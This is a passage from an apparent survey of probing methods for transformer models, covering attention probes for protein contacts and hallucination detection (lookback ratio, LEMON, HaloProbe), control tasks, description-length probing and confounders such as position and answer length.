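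None of this shows that BERT relies on these heads, and Clark and colleagues don't claim it does. They think it is important that a head has learned a grammatical relation, even if the model doesn't always need that head for a given task.

### Protein contacts

Proteins offer a label that doesn't depend on parsing conventions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so two amino acids far apart in the chain can touch. Laboratories can measure the folded structure. Protein language models are trained only on the sequences, by predicting amino acids much as BERT predicts words.

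Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, trained a logistic regression to predict contacts from the attention between pairs of amino acids, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. With their largest models, this probe outperformed a leading method that infers contacts from sets of related sequences. *A Protein Structure Prediction Approach Leveraging Transformer and CNN Integration* (2024) fitted such probes on only 20 proteins and tested them on more than 14,800. The probe on the model ESM-1b beat the older method Gremlin at short, medium and long range. Twenty proteins contain many thousands of pairs, but they are a narrow sample for learning protein folding from scratch, so most of the information must come from the model.

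Single heads also carry information about protein contacts. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) found a head that put 63.2% of its attention on contacts, although only 1.3% of all amino acid pairs are in contact. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) averaged a small group of heads, with no learned weights, and predicted contacts better than a method that perturbs the input and needs more computation. Its accuracy fell by 30 to 36 percentage points on a test designed to avoid leakage from earlier data, partly because the proteins were harder. Contact labels are measured, so they don't depend on annotators' judgment, but test proteins can still resemble ones the model has seen.

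### The lookback ratio

Apart from selecting text, the main practical use of attention probes has been to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements a model generates that the supplied source text does not support. If the source gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and the model's summary gives 1923, the wrong date is a contextual hallucination. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) hypothesised in *Lookback Lens* that such errors are related to how much a model attends to the source and how much it attends to the text it has generated.

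When the model generates token $t$ of its answer, each head divides its attention between the $N$ tokens of the context and the $t-1$ tokens already written. Chuang and colleagues average the weights over each group and compute the lookback ratio:

$$C_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i, \qquad G_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j, \qquad \mathrm{LR}_t = \frac{C_t}{C_t+G_t}$$

Suppose a head puts 70% of its attention on a context of 500 tokens and 30% on the 20 tokens written so far. The average attention per token is 0.0014 for the context and 0.015 for the written tokens, so the ratio of the context average to the sum of the two averages is about 0.09. With the same split after 60 written tokens, the ratio would be 0.22, so it rises as the answer grows.

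The context here is the whole prompt, including the instructions, so it presumably includes the first token, which is the usual attention sink. A head that puts 70% of its attention on that token would get the same ratio as one that spreads the 70% over the passage. For some heads, the ratio may therefore mostly measure inactivity rather than the reading that the name "lookback" suggests.

Chuang and colleagues probed LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads. They averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the 1,024 averages.

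To create labelled data, the researchers had the model write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions, then asked GPT-4o to mark the unsupported parts. It found none in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. The researchers did not use an existing dataset in which another model had written false statements on purpose, because a probe could learn to recognise the source of a text instead of its errors.

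People agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers, but they saw the verdict before judging it, which probably made agreement more likely. A later study, *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o's labels with an expert's on 75 samples and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are good enough to train a probe on, but some of the probe's errors will come from mistakes in GPT-4o's labels.

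### From one task to another

Chuang and colleagues tested the probe on two kinds of span. Predefined spans follow GPT-4o's annotations, so each is either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. Those annotations aren't available while a model is writing, so the more realistic test slides an eight-token window along the answer and counts a window as unsupported if it contains any unsupported text. The table gives AUROCs, with a probe on the hidden states of layer 28 for comparison.

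| Features | Trained on | Set spans, same task | Set spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

When the lookback probe moves from questions to summaries, its score drops by about six points with set spans and by 21 points, to 0.661, with windows. The score with windows is the relevant one for monitoring a model as it writes.

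The hidden-state results give reason to doubt the same-task scores. Windows should be harder than set spans because they can mix supported and unsupported text, yet the hidden-state probe does better on them (0.973 against 0.914). Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from the same answer were in both the training and test halves, the probe could succeed by recognising the answer. A larger number of training examples could also raise the score. The other-task columns avoid this overlap because the test texts come from a different dataset. There the two probes are close on set spans, with each ahead once, but the lookback probe leads by seven or eight points on windows.

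This lead probably arises because hidden states contain information about the topic, so a probe can learn which topics tend to go with errors in its training data. Lookback ratios contain much less of this information.

Chuang and colleagues next applied the probe to a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads, too many for the probe's 1,024 weights. They ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear regression, which needs no new labels, to predict each of the smaller model's ratios from those of the larger one. A probe trained on the smaller model could then score the larger one using the predicted ratios. On set spans from new questions, it reached 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. With windows, the transferred probe scored 0.624 and the directly trained one 0.637.

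The lookback probe can also be used to choose what the model writes. At each step, the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the probe selects the one it scores as best supported. On XSum, a set of news articles the probe had not been trained on, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. Hidden-state probes used the same way gave 47.5% to 48.9%, so sampling eight continuations doesn't help without a good way to choose among them. A text classifier trained on about 731,000 examples did about as well as the lookback probe, at 59.0%.

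GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged these summaries, so some of the gain could reflect its particular biases. Guided decoding changes the output by selecting among candidate texts and does not change the model's attention mechanism. The gain is therefore further evidence that the probe can detect unsupported text, but not that low attention to the source causes such text.

### A replication with other features

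Matys and colleagues retrained the lookback probe with their own prompt and datasets, and it transferred less well. They also tried four features that use only the attention to the passage, not to the instructions or the answer. The simplest adds up each head's weights on the passage. The others measure how evenly the attention is spread, how similar a head is to the others in its layer, and how far it is from the layer's average.

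The results below are for windows of eight tokens in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The first two datasets contain news articles to summarise and the last two contain questions. For each dataset, the probe was trained on the other task.

| Features | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Sum over the passage, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |
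| Sum over the passage, selected heads | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |

When trained on summaries and tested on questions, the lookback probe scores close to chance, whereas Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660. The sum over the passage transfers much better in that direction. From questions to summaries, the sum's advantage depends on selecting heads, and with all heads it does worse than the lookback ratio on XSum. Matys and colleagues chose the selection method by its performance on the test sets, so the results in the last row are somewhat optimistic.

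They suspect that the lookback ratio does worse because it counts the whole prompt, including instructions that differ between tasks. This is plausible, and leaving out the first token may help too. But the sum and the ratio also treat passage and answer length differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Matys and colleagues also corrected the timing of the attention features. A model computes its attention before it chooses the next token, so if it is about to write either "1932" or "1923", the attention weights at that step are the same whichever year it picks. Because the choice can affect attention only from the next step on, the researchers describe each token by the weights recorded one step later.

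Across LLaMA-2 and three other models, the best attention features gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 on the other task. The hidden-state probes were less stable. One fell to 0.316 on a Gemma model, so it usually ranked supported text as more suspicious than unsupported text.

### Errors without a source text

Later work uses attention features to predict mistakes in general. In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) predicted wrong answers to maths problems from the entropy of attention, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many tokens. Their logistic regression reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.70 in two small Qwen models, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for features of the output probabilities. One of the three tests had only 254 problems. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of tokens, and hard problems tend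 to need long solutions, so the probe may partly be measuring length.

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, treated each attention map as a network of tokens and summarised how widely the tokens share their attention. They tested four models on general-knowledge questions without a source text, and a linear probe reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.85. In LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral, wrong answers came with more diffuse attention, but in Phi-4 and Qwen3, tokens in wrong answers attended more to themselves. A rule learned from one model could therefore make wrong predictions in another. Jalilifard and colleagues add that their features cannot separate a failure to share context from a lack of knowledge, or from attention sinks.

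### Why head numbers do not transfer

A linear probe can fail to transfer between two models that behave alike, because it identifies heads by number. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a restaurant that closes on Mondays. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so their lookback ratios can be compared head by head. At the word "Sunday", the correlation was 0.04. Over 104 unsupported words that both models wrote, it averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

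This follows from how a layer combines its heads. If $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, $V_h$ its values and $W_h$ its part of the output matrix, the layer adds to the hidden states

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_h V_h W_h$$

A layer sums its heads' outputs, so renumbering the heads doesn't change the model, and nothing in training ties a given function to a given number. But a linear probe depends heavily on the order, because each of its weights is tied to a head number. In the two-head example from Sentinel, swapping heads A and B would reverse the ranking, putting sentence 3 first and sentence 2 last.

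LEMON is a detector whose score doesn't depend on the order of the attention heads. The version that works best for hallucinations applies one small neural network to every head in every layer, passes information from earlier tokens to later ones along the stronger attention links, and averages the results over all heads. It can therefore learn which attention patterns are informative wherever they occur, but not that a particular head, such as head 13 of layer 30, is informative. It also treats the order of layers as arbitrary, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge is a modelling choice, since that order does affect what a model computes.

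LEMON was trained on five models and tested on a sixth, with each of the six held out in turn. The texts were summaries, answers and business descriptions, all based on a source. LEMON also receives the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, so the table includes detectors with and without that information.

| Detector | Mean AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, logistic regression | 0.515 |
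| Lookback ratios after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.598 |
| Token probabilities, trained detector | 0.645 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

The lookback probe performs near chance, as expected from the argument about numbering, and matching heads by their average ratios helps only a little. LEMON beats the untrained use of token probabilities by about ten points, but training a detector on those probabilities halves the gap. Attention therefore adds about five points to what a detector can learn from the probabilities, and attention alone works slightly better than the probabilities alone.

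LEMON's average AUROC was 0.730 on the three models whose errors people had annotated and 0.658 on the three whose labels came from another language model. The difference may be due to the labels. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked a sample of the automatic labels and found that many of the labeling mistakes were supported statements marked as unsupported. Such mistakes lower the measured AUROC even if the detector works equally well, though the models themselves may also differ.

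A harder test used ten more models and two new datasets of general-knowledge questions. LEMON averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for untrained token probabilities. Individual results range from 0.55 to 0.79, but they are rough because each dataset has at most 100 answers per model. The comparison leaves out the trained detector on token probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of LEMON's lead comes from attention.

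### What transfer rules out

A probe that works on a new task has learned more than the topics, phrasing or annotators' habits in its training data. When it also works on models it wasn't trained on, its signal is unlikely to be an accident of how one model was trained. This evidence suggests that attention contains a modest but general signal of unsupported statements.

LEMON also detected errors in ten further models that were given no source passage, so that signal may not be a failure to attend to the source. LEMON may have picked up something broader, such as the model's uncertainty, or something that has little to do with truth. For instance, names, dates and numbers are easy to get wrong in any task, and attention heads may treat such tokens differently whether or not they are correct.

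A confounder present in every dataset transfers as well as the property of interest does. Suppose unsupported windows always come from the second half of an answer, while supported windows are spread evenly over the whole answer. A probe that uses only position information from the attention weights would then have an AUROC of 0.75 on every dataset and every model, despite having no information about whether the source supports a statement.

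## Control experiments on the probe itself

Even when a probe transfers to new tasks and models, it may have learned the task itself from simpler information in the features, instead of detecting something the language model computed. Suppose a probe labels each word's part of speech and gets 97% right on new text. The language model may have computed the part of speech, or its features may encode little more than the identity of each word, and the probe learned from its training labels that "bridge" is usually a noun. Either would give high accuracy on held-out data.

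### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own by giving it a second task that it can solve only by memorising. They probed the hidden states of the language model ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence, so if "bridge" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. It can then tag new sentences too, as long as their words appeared in the training data.

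A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for finding grammatical parents, in which each distinct word follows one of three rules every time it appears: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
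| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parents, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parents, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The three part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any list of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo distinguishes parts of speech. When predicting grammatical parents, the large probe was more accurate with arbitrary rules than with real grammar. Even the linear probe reached 71.2% on the control task, which is less surprising given its roughly 46,000 weights. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, mostly failed to raise selectivity, and smaller hidden layers worked better.

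Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network's, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity.

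A weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on them depends on the representation as well as the probe. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in these figures gives control-task scores of 65.2% for a linear probe on the second layer and 75.7% for the same kind of probe on the untrained network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when testing a method that probes a model through prompts. That method scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help with a control task whose labels are random.

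### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the contrast between reading out structure and learning the task is a false one. They define the information that a representation $R$ contains about a label $T$ as

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $R$. The model computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, and processing cannot add information, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, we could in principle recover the sentence from its hidden states, so the two quantities are equal.

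If BERT's hidden states are different for every sentence, they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same is true of a network with random weights, if it also keeps all sentences distinct. On this view, we should use the most accurate probe because it gives the best estimate of the information. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since part of knowing a language is remembering its words.

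Their experiments show how far this theoretical quantity is from what a probe measures. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. For parts of speech, BERT appeared to contain more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it appeared to contain 0.13 bits less. In theory BERT can't contain less, because anyone who could recover the word from its hidden state could look up the word's fastText vector. But a probe with limited data can't learn to do this. For the names of grammatical relations, BERT appeared to contain more information in all eleven languages, but at most 12% more.

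*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) analyses the error in comparing a probe's results on two tasks or inputs. The error is small when the probe fits both about equally well, and the same condition applies to comparisons with control tasks.

The argument also applies to attention features, even though they leave out so much. At full numerical precision, two different passages would hardly ever produce the same 336 attention shares in Sentinel, so in principle these numbers could identify the passage, though no realistic probe could use them that way. A claim that attention "contains" the location of the answer is therefore nearly uninformative unless it specifies how easily a probe can extract that location. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is the better question but don't offer a way to measure it.

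### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose such a measure. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible.

In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on this block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $B$ blocks and $n_1$ examples in the first block, the total is

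$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\in\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

Here $q_{b-1}(y_j\mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $b-1$ blocks gives to the correct label $y_j$, given the hidden state $x_j$. Encoding a label takes one bit if the probe gives it probability 0.5, and about 0.014 bits if the probability is 0.99. The code is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. The second method also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a complicated probe makes the code longer.

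Voita and Titov used minimum description length probing, which measures how many bits it takes to send the tags to someone who already has the model's representations. They tested it on ELMo's representations with both part-of-speech tags and arbitrary tags. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, arbitrary tags (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, arbitrary tags (kilobits) |
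|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a word's real tag can depend on its context, which these vectors lack, while its arbitrary tag never changes. But the code for the arbitrary tags is much longer than the code for the real ones, since the probe has to learn the arbitrary tags word by word. With the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight of ten probe settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

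Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When the task was to name grammatical relations, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 94.0% accurate, compared with 90.3% when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The code for the random version was 43% longer. The two methods of measuring code length don't always agree. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the first method gave a shorter code for ELMo's trained second layer than for the random one (55 kilobits against 65), but the second method gave a slightly shorter code for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

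### Why no baseline settles the matter

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that none of the usual baselines can show that a model has computed linguistic structure. They say a word's hidden state could instead store the neighbouring words, and the probe could learn the grammar from those.

A small probe could name the next word from BERT's hidden state for a single word up to 62% of the time, and the previous word up to 51%, out of more than 8,000 possible words. The probe was right at most about 12% of the time when it used BERT's word vectors before any layer had added context.

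A probe may score well because the features store information about neighbouring words, from which the probe itself learns to work out the label. A control task with arbitrary labels can't rule this out, because it tests only whether the probe can memorise. Beating word vectors without context can't rule it out either, because those vectors contain little about the neighbours. An untrained network does mix in information about the neighbours, but a trained network may beat it only by storing that information in a more usable form. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that we would need to understand the model fully before we could choose a decisive baseline, and that we would then have little need for the probe.

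Restricting the probe doesn't solve the problem. If BERT's sixth layer had already computed the grammatical structure, its advantage over context-free word vectors should be largest when the probe has few training examples. Instead, the word vectors did better with up to 512 examples for predicting grammatical parents and up to 1,024 for predicting the names of relations. In ELMo, when the probe received two copies of each word vector side by side, the word vectors did better than the first layer with up to about 2,000 examples. The second copy adds no information, so learning speed depends partly on incidental factors such as the number of inputs. This also complicates description length, because the first method of measuring it rewards fast learning.

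This objection remains unanswered, but it challenges the claim that a model represents grammar as such. A fair comparison with an untrained network can still show that training made a label easier to extract. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks, and they also treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That interpretation is too strong, since a probe that works out the grammar from stored neighbours could also be highly selective.

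### Random weights

As a control, Clark and colleagues tested their attention-and-words probe with attention weights from a BERT that kept its trained word and position vectors but had random values for all its other parameters. Even with those trained vectors, the probe found only 30% of grammatical parents, 47 percentage points fewer than with the fully trained BERT.

This gap is much larger than in the ELMo experiments, where untrained networks came within a few points of trained ones. One reason is that a hidden state in an untrained network still contains the word, which is enough to guess most parts of speech. Attention weights reflect the word only indirectly, through queries and keys, which an untrained network's random matrices scramble. The gap shows that the probe's accuracy depends on something BERT learned in training.

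A probe may do better with trained weights than with randomised ones without relying on grammar. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five that do the same for the next token. A probe can use these heads to identify adjacent words, and many words are next to their grammatical parents. Randomising the weights probably destroys these heads along with any that follow grammar, so the control can't show which kind the probe relied on.

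### Random labels

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) probed DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probes had to predict, from part of the reasoning, which of four options the model would choose. They took hidden states as input, and the most successful one pooled the states of many tokens using its own attention weights.

| Probe | Accuracy at its best layer (%) |
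|---|---|
| Attention-pooling probe | 87.98 |
| Linear probe on one token | 31.85 |
| Attention-pooling probe trained on random labels | 28.24 |

The linear probe did little better than the random-label probe. The hidden states did contain information about the coming answer, but not in a form that a linear probe could find at any given token. Boppana and colleagues might have concluded that the information was absent if they had relied on the linear probe alone.

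The 28.24% result doesn't support their conclusion that the pooling probe reads out the answer rather than working it out itself. If the training labels have nothing to do with the questions, no probe can beat chance on new questions, however capable it is. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, a probe can succeed on new text because the same words recur with the same tags. Purely random labels are useful for catching mistakes, such as test questions that leak into the training data, but they don't measure what a probe can learn.

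A test on a second dataset gives better evidence. Without further training, the pooling probe predicted 67.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to graduate-level science questions. A small probe is unlikely to have learned enough from other exam questions to solve these itself. Some of the predictions may have been easy, though, because the model's reasoning often makes the answer obvious towards the end.

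### Text-only baselines

A third control leaves out the language model and trains a simple classifier on the text. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) does this for HaluBench, a dataset for judging whether a source text supports an answer. Its classifier used only word counts from the answer, with more weight on rare words, and still reached an AUROC of 0.84 without the source or the question.

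Nobody can tell whether a source supports an answer without reading the source. The supported and unsupported answers in HaluBench must therefore differ in their wording, perhaps because of how they were produced. An AUROC of 0.84 would be a good result for most attention probes, but a probe with that score on this dataset might have detected only the wording.

Volodichev and colleagues filtered the dataset before testing their own detectors. In each detector, a small model reads the source, the question and an answer that another model may have written, and a logistic regression uses the small model's internal signals to detect errors in the answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model, attention-sink features gave an F1 of 0.769 (F1 balances missed errors against false alarms), hidden states gave 0.742, and the two together gave 0.776. Across three datasets and four model sizes, adding attention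 features to other signals significantly improved F1 in six of the twelve cases and never significantly lowered it. Adding attention features to hidden states therefore seems to help, though not in every setting.

Another control uses test cases whose surface cues suggest the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed hidden states for three yes-or-no labels, which combine into eight classes: whether a user's request calls for outside information, whether it calls for some processing of that information, and whether it calls for an action that changes something. On ordinary requests, linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.02% of the time.

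The researchers then assembled 220 misleading requests. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes on four models beat the best text-based classifier by 19.6 to 23.6 percentage points. The text-based classifiers, which included some based on word counts and on a sentence-embedding model, were trained on the same requests as the probes.

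Hidden states therefore provide information that word counts don't. The size of their advantage is harder to interpret, because Choo and colleagues chose requests that would mislead a classifier relying on wording. They also used one language model to write the requests and another to check them, which may have favoured requests that are easy for language models to understand.

### What this means for attention features

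Attention features leave a linear probe much less room to memorise. A linear classifier with $k$ parameters can typically fit any labelling of $k$ examples, but only half of the possible labellings of $2k$ examples, and almost none when there are many more. Sentinel's probe has 337 parameters and 6,000 training examples, so it can't have memorised them. The lookback probe has 1,025 parameters, and its examples come from 3,655 generated texts. Memorising is a more realistic concern for this probe because overlapping windows from the same text are nearly copies of each other.

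Clark and colleagues' attention-only probe has 288 trainable parameters, while their attention-and-words probe has 576 for every dimension of the word vectors. With 100-dimensional vectors, the larger probe has 57,600 parameters, more than the linear probe that learned 71% of arbitrary tags had. A control task with arbitrary parents would therefore be worth running on the larger probe. We would learn little from running it on the smaller probe, which never sees the words and so has no direct way to look up the arbitrary rules assigned to them.

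Attention features reflect the layout of the text. If Sentinel used a model with small random weights instead of trained ones, the products of queries and keys would all be close to zero. Each head would then spread its attention almost evenly, and the features would measure little except sentence length. The score on this untrained model would show how well the probe can perform using length alone.

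*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has the most suitable design for controlling for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the answer, which happens more often for states from early in the reasoning. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This keeps the share of positive labels at each position the same, so a probe can still learn from position but not from anything else about the state. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

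The same shuffle would work for answer-bearing sentences or unsupported windows, and it needs no new data or changes to the language model.

The studies of attention features have used only some of these controls. Clark and colleagues tested an untrained model and a baseline with word vectors and distances. They report no control with arbitrary labels, no untrained-model result for the attention-only probe, and no baseline trained on distance alone. A distance-only baseline would be especially useful, because the attention-only probe scored only three points higher than the baseline with word vectors and distances. Volodichev and colleagues checked for cues in the wording and compared attention with other internal signals, but their main comparison includes neither an untrained model nor arbitrary labels.

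Sentinel's strongest control is to change the question while keeping the document the same. This rules out sentence length and position as the main explanation for its results more directly than testing an untrained model would. The lookback probe's main safeguard is a test on a second task, where its AUROC for windows was about 0.66, but cues shared by both tasks could contribute to that score. A classifier given only the generated words, like the one on HaluBench, would show how much of the 0.66 depends on information about attention to the source.

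## Length, position and other correlates of the label

Control experiments can show that a probe gets its information from the language model, but that information may be about something other than the label. Attention weights depend heavily on a token's position and how much text comes before it, so confounders such as position and length are a bigger problem for attention features than memorisation is.

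### Position and repetition in image captions

The clearest example comes from vision-language models, which write text in response to an image and a prompt and sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image. Earlier work had found that a model attends more to the image when it names an object that is there than when it invents one. This fits the intuition that invented objects come from language patterns the model has learned rather than from the image.

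Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, had the model LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 photographs and measured how strongly each object word attended to the image, averaged over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Overall, words for correct objects attended to the image more than words for hallucinated ones. But at most individual positions in the caption, words for hallucinated objects attended to the image as much or more.

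This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its subgroups. It arises here because attention to the image falls as the caption goes on, and correct objects tend to come earlier. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Object words | Attention if early | Attention if late | Share that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
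| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The average attention is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 for correct words and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16 for hallucinated words. Correct words have the higher average, although they get less attention than hallucinated words at both positions, because 80% of them are at the position that gets more attention, compared with 20% of hallucinated words.

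If every word had exactly the attention in the table, ranking words by attention would give an AUROC of 0.64 for detecting correct objects. A correct word outranks a hallucinated one only when the correct word is early and the hallucinated word is late, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 of all pairs. Within either the early words or the late words alone, the AUROC would be 0. A linear probe with attention as its only feature would learn that high attention indicates a correct object, but a probe that also received the position would learn that high attention indicates a hallucinated one.

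The model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than in later mentions. Captions repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones, so hallucinated words are more often first mentions. This raises the average attention to the image for these words at any given position. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

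Correct objects seem to get more attention than invented ones if we ignore position and repetition, and less if we control for position alone. There is hardly any difference once we control for both, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model gives more attention to either kind. These results are for attention averaged over many heads, and attention in individual heads may still differ between the two kinds of object.

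### Separating the evidence

Position helps to predict errors, so it is worth keeping if the only goal is to detect them. But a classifier may learn the easy cues and little else. Hallucinated objects are also rare enough that labelling every object as correct gives an accuracy of over 84%.

Zohrabi and colleagues train two classifiers. The main one, $f$, receives attention from individual heads, measures of the model's confidence, and the word's position and repetition. Its training data contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated words for each combination of position and repetition. The researchers can do this by repeating examples of the rarer class. Position and repetition alone then don't predict whether a word is hallucinated, so $f$ has to learn from the attention and confidence measures.

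The other classifier, $g$, predicts the label from position and repetition alone, using the original unbalanced data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the probability that an object is correct:

$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}$$

If the internal signals suggest an error, with $f = 0.3$, $p$ is still 0.89 at an early position where 95% of objects are correct, but only 0.3 at a late position where half are.

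The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.902 for the best earlier method, though the two were tested on different random samples of photographs. Zohrabi and colleagues also used the detector to choose between candidate captions or to mark objects for removal. This table gives the percentage of captions that still contained a hallucinated object, averaged over three such settings:

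| Detector | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2 |
| Full | 19.4 |
| Without attention from individual heads | 22.0 |
| Without balanced training and $g$ | 25.8 |
| Without position and repetition | 36.1 |

Taking away the attention of individual heads costs 2.6 points, while taking away position and repetition costs 16.7. Most of what the detector needs is therefore available from the caption and the model's confidence. The high AUROC of the full detector says little about how much attention contributes. A better measure would be the AUROC of $f$ on test data with the same balance as its training data. (Also, $f$ is a small neural network with two layers, so a linear probe might extract less.)

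### Answer length

Length is an even stronger predictor in some text datasets. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, used the number of tokens alone to detect hallucinated answers. The AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on HaluEval therefore does worse than counting tokens.

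Answer length can also correlate with the scores of detectors that don't use attention weights. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that use output probabilities or hidden states on questions without a source text. The scores of one hidden-state method, Eigenscore, correlated with answer length at 0.83 in a Llama model and 0.89 in a Mistral model.
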